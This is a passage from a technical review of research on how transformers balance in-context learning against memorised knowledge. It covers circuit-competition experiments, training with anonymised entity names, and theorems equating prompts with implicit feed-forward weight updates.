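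Both strategies use the same second-layer attention heads, which attend to a label and copy it, but they differ in the first layer. While the model learns from context, first-layer heads attend from each label to the image before it, as the previous-token head of an induction circuit does. Later they attend from each label to itself, so the second layer no longer receives the pairing shown in the sequence. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the model, its behaviour hardly changed, except at the very start of training.

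The strategies therefore compete for the first layer but share the second, a relationship Singh and colleagues call "coopetition". This sharing helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. On data with new random labels in every sequence, where memorising is useless, the model learned from context very slowly. It learned much faster when the researchers gave it second-layer and output weights from a model that had already settled on the later strategy.

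They summarise the dynamics in a small mathematical model. It has four vectors to learn, a, b, c and d, with the targets A, B, C and D:

loss = (|ABC − abc|² + μ) · |DBC − dbc|² + α · |ad|²

A product such as abc stands for all the products of the vectors' entries. The vectors b and c represent the shared second layer, a represents the first layer's role in learning from context, and d represents its role in the later strategy. The last term penalises having both a and d. In the simulation, d has 160 entries and the others have 20, so a is learned faster. But because μ is positive, only the later strategy can bring the loss to zero, so a eventually shrinks back to 0.

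With μ = 0, the faster strategy stays. This suggested that in-context learning would last if it were as accurate as the competing strategy. The researchers therefore made matching easier by using the same drawing in the context and the query, instead of two different drawings of the same character. In-context learning then persisted throughout training, both in the small model and in a 12-layer transformer with feed-forward layers.

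Adding feed-forward layers to the two-layer model gave similar results in the main setting. But with only five drawings per character, in-context learning faded and then returned. With few characters and few drawings, the model could also produce many more labels from memory, without seeing them in the sequence. This fits the view that feed-forward layers help with recall, but the researchers did not trace where those labels were stored.

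### A race between two circuits

Reddy (2023) and Nguyen and Reddy (2024) explain such results by how quickly a model learns to memorise or to use context. Suppose a model needs to see each association about 50 times to memorise it and sees one per training step. Memorising K associations then takes about 50 · K steps. A context circuit can learn from every sequence, whichever association it contains, so its learning time depends little on K. If the circuit needs 50,000 steps, the model memorises first when there are 100 associations (5,000 steps) and learns to use context first when there are 10,000 (500,000 steps to memorise). Both take equally long at K = 1,000.

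Winning the race matters because the first circuit to succeed removes the error that would have trained the other. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, describe this with a prediction that mixes two circuits:

p = θ · p(context) + (1 − θ) · p(memory)

The training signal for the context circuit is proportional to θ / p, where θ is the weight the model gives that circuit and p is the model's probability for the right answer. Suppose θ starts at 0.5 and both circuits give the right answer a probability of 0.1, so the signal is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If memorisation finishes first, with the memory circuit giving the right answer a probability of 0.9 and θ down to 0.05, the combined probability is 0.86 and the signal is 0.05 / 0.86, or about 0.06. The context circuit now learns more than 80 times more slowly, even if it would have ended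 up just as accurate.

### Four ways to continue a sequence

Gibson and colleagues tested this account on sequences from Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and a table with the probability of every possible next state. The researchers trained two-layer transformers, with a feed-forward layer in each layer, on sequences from K different chains. Depending on K and the training time, the models used one of four strategies:

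| | One-point statistics (how often each state occurs) | Two-point statistics (which state follows which) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Predict each state by its frequency in the sequence | Predict what usually followed the current state earlier in the sequence |
| Memorising | Use the frequencies to identify the chain, then use its stored table | Use the pairs to identify the chain, then use its stored table |

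For example, if the current state has occurred 20 times before and state B followed it 11 times, two-point generalising gives B a probability of (11 + 1) / (20 + 10), or 0.4, where the added 1 and 10 correct for small samples. This method works for any chain. The memorising strategies fail on new chains but need much less text for familiar ones. With 128 chains, ideal two-point memorising is close to its best after about 100 states, while ideal two-point generalising needs about 10,000 to match it.

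All the models began with one-point generalising. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then memorised, at first using one-point statistics and gradually using two-point statistics. With more chains, they switched abruptly to two-point generalising when an induction head formed. At 94 chains, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. Some models formed the head early, and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

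Two interventions support the idea of a race at this boundary. When the researchers slowed the first layer's learning to attend to the previous state, which the induction head needs, the number of chains at the boundary roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the second feed-forward layer the identity of the current chain, that number rose about tenfold.

Models trained on just over 94 chains later switched to memorising, much as in-context learning faded in the character task. The time before this switch grew rapidly with K, and Gibson and colleagues estimate that the switch would never happen beyond roughly 7,000 chains. This upper limit seems to depend on capacity rather than speed, because the model can no longer store and retrieve so many tables. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, and a different method gave about 5,000.

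### The part of the feed-forward layers

To find the circuit behind each strategy, the researchers removed one connection at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The feed-forward layers had a different function in each circuit:

| Strategy | First feed-forward layer | Second feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| One-point generalising | Turns the average of the states into a prediction | No essential part |
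| One-point memorising | Combines the average with the current state | Helps to retrieve the stored table |
| Two-point generalising | Re-encodes each state and its predecessor for the induction head | Turns the head's output into a prediction |
| Two-point memorising | Encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector | Combines the average of these vectors with the current state and supplies the stored probabilities |

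A simplified transformer without feed-forward layers made the same abrupt switch, so two-point generalising does not require the first feed-forward layer. The trained model uses that layer even though attention alone could do the matching.

Two-point memorising does need a non-linear layer. The second attention layer averages over the whole sequence, and an average of linear codes for pairs would only show how often each state occurs, so ABABAB and AAABBB would look almost the same. A non-linear layer can give the pair AB its own code, so the average also reflects the order of the states.

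That average identifies the chain, much as a function vector identifies a task. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the average from one chain's sequence while the model was processing another's, the model predicted the next state from the first chain's table. The second feed-forward layer thus works as a memory that takes a chain's identity and a current state as input. In a reduced version of this circuit, giving that layer one fewer hidden layer cut the number of chains the model could memorise to a tenth, while adding depth to the first feed-forward layer had little effect.

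But the same circuit does not always memorise. With enough chains and a large enough average vector, the reduced version learned to read the transition probabilities from the vector and could predict new chains. Whether a feed-forward layer stores the answers or computes them from the context can therefore depend on the training data. The circuit for two-point memorising is clearest with 32 chains, and with 64 or 128 the model needed many additional connections to work well.

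### From labels to facts

Of these experiments, the test with swapped labels is the closest to a prompt that contradicts a memorised fact. Even there, both labels appear in the sequence, whereas the Polish prompt mentions London but not Warsaw. The two-layer model could hardly ever produce a label it had not just seen. Language models can produce answers that are absent from the prompt, so they must memorise differently and may not use the shared circuit to handle the conflict.

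The character task also differs from language modelling in its training data. Its contexts never contradicted the stored labels, so training did not teach the model which to follow when the two disagree. Chan and colleagues say that neither answer is the correct one. Language models train on text that includes outdated articles, errors and fiction, and can learn when a text is worth following.

The amount of repetition also matters. Memory dominated in the two-layer model after about 20 million sequences, by which time the model had trained on each character's label roughly 1,600 times. A language model's training data may repeat common facts that often, but not rare ones. The theory would then predict a stronger preference for memory on common facts, as in the Pythia models. In Qwen3-14B, however, a country's frequency made no difference. The toy tasks give plausible reasons why the balance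 between memory and context depends on the data, but they can't predict which answer a given language model will give.

### Removing names from the training text

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to real text. Before training, software replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each placeholder refers to the same entity throughout a document, but to a different entity in the next. The model can therefore learn how sentences about people work, but has little chance to learn facts about a particular person. Dates and numbers stayed in the text, and the software missed about 13% of names.

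The researchers trained models in pairs, one on text with the names and one on text without them, and fine-tuned both for each test. The models had 135 million to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 20 billion tokens. For the anonymised models, placeholders also replaced the names in the test questions and passages, and software restored the names in their answers. The table gives results for models with 1.7 billion parameters. Those in the last two rows trained on 10 billion tokens and the others on 2.5 billion.

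| Test | Standard model | Anonymised model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA facts, no passage | 34.7 | 3.9 |
| SQuAD questions, no passage | 33.4 | 1.8 |
| LAMA facts, with passage | 43.2 | 48.5 |
| SQuAD questions, with passage | 55.9 | 59.8 |
| FEVER fact-checking, with evidence | 86.9 | 94.7 |
| Natural Questions, with search results | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, with search results | 52.8 | 63.4 |

Cohen and colleagues report that recall was just as low, 2.9% on average, when the questions contained real names, so the loss isn't simply due to unanswerable questions such as where PERSON184 was born. Training has to omit the names from the start for recall to fall this far. When the researchers continued training a standard model on anonymised text, recall fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%.

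The gains are harder to interpret, because a placeholder is a single token that indicates what kind of thing it names and so may be easier to find and copy than a real name. Replacing names with random other names during training, which also breaks the link between a name and its facts, raised the score on Natural Questions only to 38.1. On FEVER, the anonymised model scored 89.6 when tested with real names, below its 93.8 with placeholders but above all the standard models. This suggests that the placeholder format does not explain all of the gains, although other figures from the same comparison do not match the paper's main results.

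The anonymised models lost almost all recall and declined to answer more often (19% of Natural Questions, compared with 11%), which helps only if the answer would have been wrong. On general language tests, a 1-billion-parameter version scored slightly higher overall than the standard model, 65.8 against 64.4, but was worse at distinguishing the senses of a word. Users would also need the software that replaces and restores names.

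Cohen and colleagues did not test passages that contradict a fact the standard model had memorised. Their closest experiment added irrelevant or misleading sentences to the evidence, which lowered the standard model's score from 91.2 to 78.5 and the anonymised model's from 92.0 to 82.6. A model without stored facts should follow a corrected document more readily, but it would also have nothing to check a false one against. For almost every fact, it would have the limitation that GPT-5.1 had in Lai and Huang's test with news too recent for its training data.

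## Is reading a prompt the same as rewriting the feed-forward weights?

Reading a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. But attention changes the vectors that reach the feed-forward layers, and a layer with different weights could produce the same output from the original vectors. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) derived a weight change that produces exactly the same output. They suggest that this may be why language models can learn in context. If they are right, a prompt stating that London is the capital of Poland might affect the stored association between Poland and Warsaw much as editing the weights does.

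### Deriving the update

Take one transformer block and the token at the final position, the query x. Let A(x) be the vector that attention produces for the query alone, and A(C, x) the vector it produces when the context C comes before the query. Their difference is

D = A(C, x) − A(x)

In the simplest version, the feed-forward layer receives only this attention output. It first multiplies the vector by a matrix W, whose rows are the layer's keys. We want a change dW that makes up for the missing context:

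(W + dW) A(x) = W A(C, x)

Subtracting W A(x) from both sides leaves dW A(x) = W D. Dherin and colleagues' solution is

dW = (W D) A(x)^T / |A(x)|²

When this matrix multiplies A(x), the product A(x)^T A(x) equals |A(x)|² and cancels the denominator, which leaves W D. The rest of the feed-forward layer then receives the same numbers as it would with the context, so it produces the same output. This requires only that A(x) is not zero.

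The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. Here dW is a column, W D, times a row, A(x)^T. Multiplying any vector by dW gives a multiple of W D, so its rank is one (or zero, if the context makes no difference to W A(x)). Many other matrices also satisfy the equation, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries and has no effect on inputs perpendicular to A(x).

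For example, let W be the identity matrix, A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 2). Then D = (0, 2), and dW has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). The new matrix W + dW has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). It maps A(x) to (1, 2), the same vector that W gives for A(C, x).

In key-value memory terms, the second key is (0, 1) before the update. It does not match the query alone, but it matches the query in context with a strength of 2. The update changes this key to (2, 1), which matches the query alone with the same strength. The values stay the same. The prompt changes the memory coefficients for this input, and the formula represents that as a change to the keys.

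A researcher can also remove only part of the context. In the Polish prompt, they could remove the false statement and keep the question. A(x) would then be the vector that attention computes from the question, and dW would represent the effect of the false statement alone.

### The residual connection

In a real transformer, a block outputs the vector after attention plus the feed-forward layer's contribution. Changing W corrects the second part but not the first. In the example, the first part would still be (1, 0), although with the context it would be (1, 2). The missing piece is D, so Dherin and colleagues add it to the bias at the end of the feed-forward layer:

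db = D

This bias contains exactly what attention would have added because of the context. If a head copies London to the final position, the head's contribution becomes part of the feed-forward bias. The equation therefore represents this information in the feed-forward layer, regardless of whether that layer or attention supplied it in the network.

### Tests on linear regression

Dherin and colleagues tested the formula on transformers trained to infer linear functions from examples. Each prompt lists two-dimensional points with their values under a new linear function with random coefficients, and ends with a query point whose value the model must predict. In a model with ten blocks, the prediction from the full prompt and the prediction from the query point alone with updated weights agreed to about 10⁻⁶.

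In an earlier version of the test, with a single block and no residual connection around the feed-forward layer, the two prediction errors agreed at every checkpoint during training. The equation therefore held both before and after the model had learned the task. We should expect this from an exact identity, so the agreement is not evidence about how the model learns.

The researchers also calculated the update for the first example alone, then for the first two, and so on. The difference between successive updates shrank towards zero as the context grew, which they compare to gradient descent approaching a solution. But attention takes a weighted average over the context, and the hundredth item usually changes an average less than the second does, so some of this shrinking would probably occur even in a model that had learned nothing.

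In a third experiment, they fine-tuned the first feed-forward matrix on the same examples, one at a time. The error on a new point fell along similar but not identical curves under fine-tuning and under the implicit updates. Both were estimating the same two coefficients from the same data, so similar curves do not show that the two methods work the same way.

### Other positions and later blocks

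In December 2025, Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every token position, to later blocks and to a more realistic block design. The first version of the theorem for residual connections had left the query's own vector out of the feed-forward layer's input. Innocenti and Achour use the full input instead, including normalisation. With f for the input without context and g for the input with it, the update becomes

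dW = W (g − f) f^T / |f|²

The formula closely matched the outputs of five-block transformers on the regression task. For a given prompt, the similarities in direction between updates at different token positions followed much the same pattern in every block. The updates for the last token showed no consistent relation from one block to another.

Extending the equation to other positions shows how little it requires. One side is the block's output at any chosen token, while the other always starts from the query alone, so the update must also make up for the difference between the two tokens. In the Polish prompt, some update would make a block that receives only the final colon produce the output for the word "London", but this would not mean that the model treats a colon as a city.

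### Current language models

Many recent models have no bias terms, so the original correction for the residual connection does not apply to them. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found replacements. In Llama models, a rank-one change to the last feed-forward matrix can add D. In Gemma models, a normalisation step follows that matrix, and changing the step's scaling factors can add D instead. To remove the context from a whole network, they first update the first block so that its output for the query is the same as it was with the context. The second block then receives the same input for the query as before and can be updated in the same way, and so on to the last block.

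They tried this on Gemma 3 1B with a request for a Martian weather forecast by an annoyed robot. For each new token, they calculated new weight updates that encoded the request and everything generated so far. With 32-bit numbers, the updated model chose the same token as the original every time. With 16-bit numbers, it matched the original on 87.5% of tokens, and on all of them after the researchers switched to a more stable formula. The method also worked for prompts with images in Gemma 3 4B and for text in Falcon-7B.

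Two other results in the paper make it harder to give the feed-forward layers a special role. In GPT-J, attention and the feed-forward layer run in parallel, so a block's feed-forward layer never receives what attention adds in that block. An update still exists, because new weights can make the feed-forward layer output whatever attention would have contributed. In theory, the last layer alone could also absorb the whole context, although this causes numerical problems in practice. The location of the update therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice and cannot show where in the network the prompt has its effect.

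Goldwaser and colleagues found a design for which the method fails. If the feed-forward layer ends in a normalisation step with fixed scaling factors, the length of its output is capped, so a large enough D cannot fit. They know of no real model built this way.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

Dherin and colleagues also describe the successive updates as steps of gradient descent. If W(i) is the matrix after absorbing the first i tokens of context, then

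W(i+1) = W(i) − h · G(i), with the loss L(i) = trace(G(i)^T W)

where h = 1 / |A(x)|². The gradient of this loss is G(i), and G(i) is the step itself with its sign reversed, divided by h. Any sequence of matrices can be written like this. Suppose a single weight goes from 1 to 3 and then to 2. With a learning rate of 1, these are gradient steps on the losses −2w and w. The losses come from the steps we already know, so they do not explain them.

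Earlier work made a claim that an experiment could have refuted. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer without softmax can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Consider a linear model whose weights start at zero. After one step with learning rate η on N examples, each a point x(i) with the value y(i), its prediction for a new point x is

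prediction = (η / N) · sum over i of y(i) · (x(i) · x)

An attention layer without softmax can compute this sum directly if its keys are the points, its values are the values at those points and its query is the new point. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new point 3 and η = 0.4, the sum is 0.2 · (2 · 3 + 4 · 6) = 6. Gradient descent gives a weight of 2, so it also predicts 2 · 3 = 6.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on regression tasks, it performed like one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched their construction after allowing for equivalent rescalings. Training could have led to other weights, so this match is evidence about the procedure that training produces. In this account, the linear model being updated exists only within the attention computation, so its weights are not feed-forward weights. Feed-forward layers can instead transform the points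 first, so that attention can fit nonlinear functions. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

It is doubtful that the account applies to language models. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that the models in such studies train only on sequences of examples, while language models train on ordinary text. If LLaMa-7B followed von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in its key and query matrices would be zero, but the real matrices are far less sparse. Gradient descent on a whole batch also gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, while reordering eight examples changes LLaMa-7B's output. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

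The argument about order does not count against Dherin and colleagues' theorem. Their update comes from A(C, x), so if reordering the prompt changes the model's output, the update changes to match. But Shen and colleagues also require an equivalent learning procedure to turn the examples into one set of weights that works for every new query. The implicit updates don't meet this requirement because each query needs its own update.

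### The dual form

The dual form that Irie and colleagues studied makes the same kind of translation in the opposite direction, from real weight changes during training to a memory of past training inputs. In the same notation, the effect of Dherin and colleagues' update on any input v is

(W + dW) v = W v + (W D / |A(x)|²) · (A(x) · v)

The last term has the form of one more stored training example, with A(x) as the key and W D / |A(x)|² in place of the error signal.

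In a trained layer, however, each error signal came from an actual prediction, and its contribution stays in the weights. Irie and colleagues point out that nothing is forgotten in this form, although a contribution affects the output only if the new input resembles the training input that produced it. They used this form to examine which training examples influence small image classifiers and language models at test time. The extra term for a prompt does not come from prediction errors, and the model never calculates or stores it.

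### Stored facts and conflicting prompts

An edit to a stored fact should still work when someone asks the question differently, but the implicit update is not guaranteed to. In the earlier example, dW had the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). For a second query with A(x) = (0, 1), this update changes nothing, even if the context would have changed that query's vector a lot. For a third with A(x) = (3, 0), it adds (0, 6), whether or not the context would have done so. An update that matches the context's effect on one query is therefore not evidence that the prompt has changed the association between Poland and Warsaw.

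The theorem also doesn't predict whether the model will answer London or Warsaw. To find D, a researcher must first run the model with the prompt, and the updated model gives the same answer the model gave in that run.

Outvoting and suppression also both fit the equation. If heads copy London to the final position and outvote the memory, the bias change there includes London. If the false statement suppresses recall at the second "Poland", the update at that word changes the keys so that the units that add Warsaw respond less. A researcher could look for suppression by removing the false statement and examining the update, but comparing the memory coefficients with and without the statement would give the same information without any updates.

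The theorem is also too general to explain why some models learn in context and others do not. It holds for any layer that can take in context and is followed by a linear map. Dherin and colleagues note that this includes recurrent networks, but those in Chan and colleagues' experiments did not learn in context.

### The case for the theorem, and a reusable update

Dherin and colleagues regard this generality as a strength. Earlier theories needed attention without softmax and prompts made of example pairs, whereas theirs allows ordinary attention and any text. They suggest that in-context learning may depend less on the details of attention than on a general property of neural networks, namely that a change in a layer's input can be exchanged for a change in its weights. They also link their theory to practical methods, since ROME makes rank-one changes to feed-forward matrices and the bias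 change resembles a function vector. Goldwaser and colleagues are more cautious, calling their framework descriptive and stating that it does not show that a transformer carries out this learning procedure.

The link to practice has led to a method that really does change the weights. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, combine the updates for many tokens into one fixed update. The bias change is the average of the individual differences D. If a(i) is the attention output without the instruction for token i, and D(i) the difference the instruction makes, the matrix change M is the one that minimises

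sum over i of |M a(i) − W D(i)|²

A single matrix usually cannot satisfy all these conditions exactly, so the result is a compromise. The researchers tested this on Gemma 3 1B by comparing the original model, with an instruction in its prompt, to the changed model without the instruction.

| Task | Original model with prompt | Changed model without prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 100% | 100% |
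| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Invented dictionary, 4 entries | 100% | 100% |
| Invented dictionary, 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

A fixed update can thus replace some instructions almost completely. It did much worse on capitals, where the instruction must make the model retrieve a different stored fact for each country. The paper does not explain why, but the right change may differ too much between countries for a single matrix to capture.

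The dictionaries are closer to the Polish prompt, because the prompt supplies the associations. The changed model recalled most of them, but its accuracy fell considerably when the questions had a different form from those used to calculate the update. The entries were also invented, so no stored answer competed with them in the way that London competes with Warsaw.
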